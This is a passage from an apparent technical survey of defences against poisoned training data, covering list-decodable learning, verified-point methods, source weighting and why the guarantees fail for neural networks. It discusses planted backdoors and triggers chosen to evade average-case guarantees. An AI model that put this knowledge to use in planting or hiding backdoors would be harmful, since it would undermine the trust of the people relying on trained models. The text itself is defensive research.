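Restricting the form of the model can also help. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, in the most general case, no efficient method can distinguish a robust model from one with a planted backdoor. The paper's algorithm learns classifiers whose structure a user can check. An untrusted company could do all the training, and the user would reject any model that lacked this structure or failed a robustness test. The guarantee requires well-behaved input data and depends on an assumption from complexity theory that randomness does not fundamentally speed up computation. It does not cover ordinary neural networks.

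### Learning when most of the data are corrupt

Under some conditions, a few trusted examples are enough even if most of the data are poisoned. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced the semi-verified model for this situation. The learner receives $n$ untrusted points, of which a fraction $\alpha$ come from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. It also receives a small number $k$ of verified points from that distribution.

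Without verified points, no method can guarantee a single correct answer when half of the data are poisoned. The attacker can add a shifted copy of the honest data, and the learner cannot tell which is the original. This is why Meta-Sift could choose the wrong pair in the example with clean points at 1 and 1.2 and two poisoned points at 8. A learner could instead return both possible means, 1.1 and 8. List-decodable learning generalises this idea by returning a short list of candidates and guaranteeing that at least one is accurate. In the example, a single verified value near 1.1 would then identify the correct mean.

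The list can be short because poison that resembles the honest data has a limited effect, while poison that differs greatly from it forms a separate group. To create a convincing false candidate, the attacker needs a group about as large as the honest one, and the dataset has room for only about $1/\alpha$ such groups. With $\alpha=0.1$, the list has about ten candidates. By the formula above, choosing among ten models with 200 trusted examples gives a margin of 0.12. The number of trusted examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

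Conversely, a method that needs verified points can be used without them to produce a list of candidate results. Suppose the method needs three verified points and a quarter of the untrusted data are honest. A learner can draw three untrusted points at random, treat them as verified and run the method. All three are honest with probability 1/64, so 190 such draws have a 95% chance of including at least one group of three honest points. The 190 results form the list.

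One of Charikar and colleagues' theorems concerns estimating a mean $\mu$ in $d$ dimensions. It requires the honest distribution to have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and it requires $n\ge d/\alpha$. An efficient algorithm can then, with high probability, return a list whose length is at most proportional to $1/\alpha$ and which contains a candidate $\hat\mu$ with

$$\|\hat\mu-\mu\|\le C\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}},$$

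where $C$ is a constant. If at least 51% of the points are honest, one candidate is enough and the learner needs no verified points.

With $\alpha=0.1$ and, for illustration, $C=1$, the error is at most $5.5\sigma$. In 10,000 dimensions, a single honest point is typically $100\sigma$ from the mean, and a defender using only verified points would need to average more than 300 of them to get within $5.5\sigma$. Most of the accuracy comes from the untrusted data, and the verified points are needed only to identify the right candidate.

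The algorithm gives each point its own parameters and minimises the total loss plus a penalty on the size of an ellipse containing all the parameters, which keeps them close together. It then checks whether an average of the parameters of many other points would fit each point nearly as well as its own. It reduces the weight of points that fail and repeats both steps until the ellipse is small enough. It then clusters the results and reruns the procedure on each cluster to produce the list. Like the bilevel defences, this method learns example weights, but it bases them on agreement among the untrusted points instead of the loss on trusted data.

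### How far a few verified points can go

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found the exact limit in a model of crowdsourced reviews. Each reviewer gives yes-or-no answers about $r$ randomly chosen items. Good reviewers make up a fraction $\alpha$ and answer each question wrongly with probability $p$. A learner can recover nearly all the answers from a fixed number of verified ones, regardless of the number of items, if

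$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

If good reviewers make no mistakes and each review ten items, they need to make up only slightly more than 1 in 1,024 of all reviewers.

If each reviewer rates two items and good reviewers make no mistakes, the learner needs more than a quarter of the reviewers to be good. Suppose the correct answers for a pair of items are "yes, yes" and exactly a quarter of the reviewers are good. The others can split equally among the three remaining combinations, so that all four appear equally often and the reviews contain no information. If more than a quarter are good, "yes, yes" appears more than a quarter of the time, so at least one other combination appears less than a quarter of the time, and the learner can rule it out. After doing this for every pair, the learner needs only a few verified answers to choose among the remaining possibilities. However, the number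 of reviewers needed grows roughly as the number of items to the power $r$, where $r$ is the number of items each reviewer rates. With 1,000 items and ten reviews per reviewer, that is about $10^{30}$ reviewers.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can make the best candidate much more accurate. They assume that the honest data follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the mean, the list needs a length of about

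$$L=\exp\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

with a constant factor in the exponent, and about $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ verified points are enough to choose from it. Neither number depends on the dimension. With $\alpha=0.25$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and all constants set to 1, the learner needs about 31 verified points. Averaging verified points alone would take 40,000 in 10,000 dimensions. But with the same constants, the algorithm would need more than $10^{30}$ untrusted points, so the result shows what is possible in principle and is not a practical defence.

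### Weighting whole sources

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, developed a more practical method for data from several sources. They compare each source with a trusted reference set, using a measure called the discrepancy. This is the largest difference between a predictor's average loss on the source and its average loss on the reference set, over all predictors that the learner might use. With $d_i$ for the discrepancy of source $i$ and $m_i$ for its number of examples, they choose source weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to 1 and minimise

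$$\sum_i\lambda_i d_i+c\,\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{m_i}}.$$

The left-hand term favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the right-hand term favours using as much data as possible. Cross-validation on the reference set determines $c$.

Suppose three sources have 100 examples each and discrepancies of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, and $c=1$. Equal weights give a total of 0.26. Dividing the weight equally between the two good sources gives 0.12, while using only one of them gives 0.15. The method therefore drops the bad source and keeps both good ones.

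Konstantinov and Lampert prove an upper limit on the expected loss of a model trained with any given set of weights. The limit depends on the weighted discrepancies, the amount of data and the flexibility of the model. The theorem requires a bounded loss, independent examples within each source and an exact solution to the weighted training problem.

In one experiment, the method classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using 100 trusted reviews of one product and 100 reviews of each of 956 others. Its average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for pooling all the reviews. A further 510 image tests covered 85 animal attributes and six kinds of corruption, with 500 trusted images and 59 other sources of 500 images each. When 50 of the sources were corrupt, the method clearly beat training on the trusted images alone in 442 tests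 and never did clearly worse. When all 59 were corrupt, it did about as well as training on the trusted images alone. This evidence is stronger than that for several of the bilevel defences, which were not compared with training on trusted data alone. However, the models were linear, and the corruptions, such as shuffled labels and blurred images, were not designed by an attacker.

Because the discrepancy compares the data directly, it can also reveal some poison that the trusted loss misses. For example, a predictor that ignores a trigger does well on the reference set but badly on mislabelled examples with the trigger. But if only 1% of a source is poisoned and the rest matches the reference distribution, the poison can change a predictor's expected error rate on that source by at most 0.01, which is too small to detect with a few hundred reference examples.

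### When to discard the untrusted data

If the defender knows roughly how reliable each sample is, it may be best to ignore the less reliable ones. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, assume that each sample has its own known probability of corruption. For estimating the mean of data within a ball of radius $r$, the lowest achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor,

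$$r^2\,\min_t\left(\frac{1}{N(t)}+t^2\right),$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of samples with a corruption probability of at most $t$. A learner can achieve this by averaging those samples and discarding the rest.

Suppose there are 100 trusted samples and 10,000 untrusted ones. With the trusted samples alone, the value in the brackets is 0.01. Adding the untrusted samples lowers it to 0.0026 if each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, but raises it to 0.04 if the chance is 20%, in which case the defender should use only the trusted samples. The break-even point is a chance of about 10%.

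This rule is not always best for high-dimensional Gaussian data. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that, in the semi-verified setting, their upper bound on the error would grow without limit as the dimension increased, whereas earlier algorithms keep the error independent of dimension. When the dimension is high, the average of a few trusted points is very inaccurate, so even mostly corrupt data can help. The best possible rule for this case is still unknown.

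### Why the guarantees do not cover neural networks

Charikar and colleagues assume that each example's loss is a convex function of the parameters, which makes it safe to average good solutions. The assumption fails even for a tiny neural network that predicts $\theta_1\theta_2x$. If the correct prediction is $x$, the parameters $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are both perfect, but their average is $(0,0)$, which always predicts zero.

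A useful guarantee requires more than convexity. For linear classification with the logistic loss, Charikar and colleagues call their bound "essentially vacuous". It allows an excess loss proportional to $1/\sqrt\alpha$, while a model with all its parameters at zero has a loss of only 0.69. One of their general conditions requires at least as many honest examples as parameters. The network in the main I-BAU experiments has about 300,000 parameters, six times the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

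The theoretical guarantees also cover approximate training poorly. The theorems of Charikar and colleagues and of Konstantinov and Lampert apply to solutions of their optimisation problems, whereas the neural-network defences take a limited number of training steps and often look only one step ahead. Bao and colleagues allow for a limited number of inner steps and non-convex losses, but their bound then becomes very weak because each inner step multiplies it by the square of a factor. If that factor is 1.01, 512 steps multiply the bound by $1.01^{2\times 512}$, or about 27,000, while 200 trusted examples divide it by only 200.

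Even if these theorems extended to neural networks, they would not rule out a backdoor. They guarantee only average performance on the honest distribution, and an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in it.
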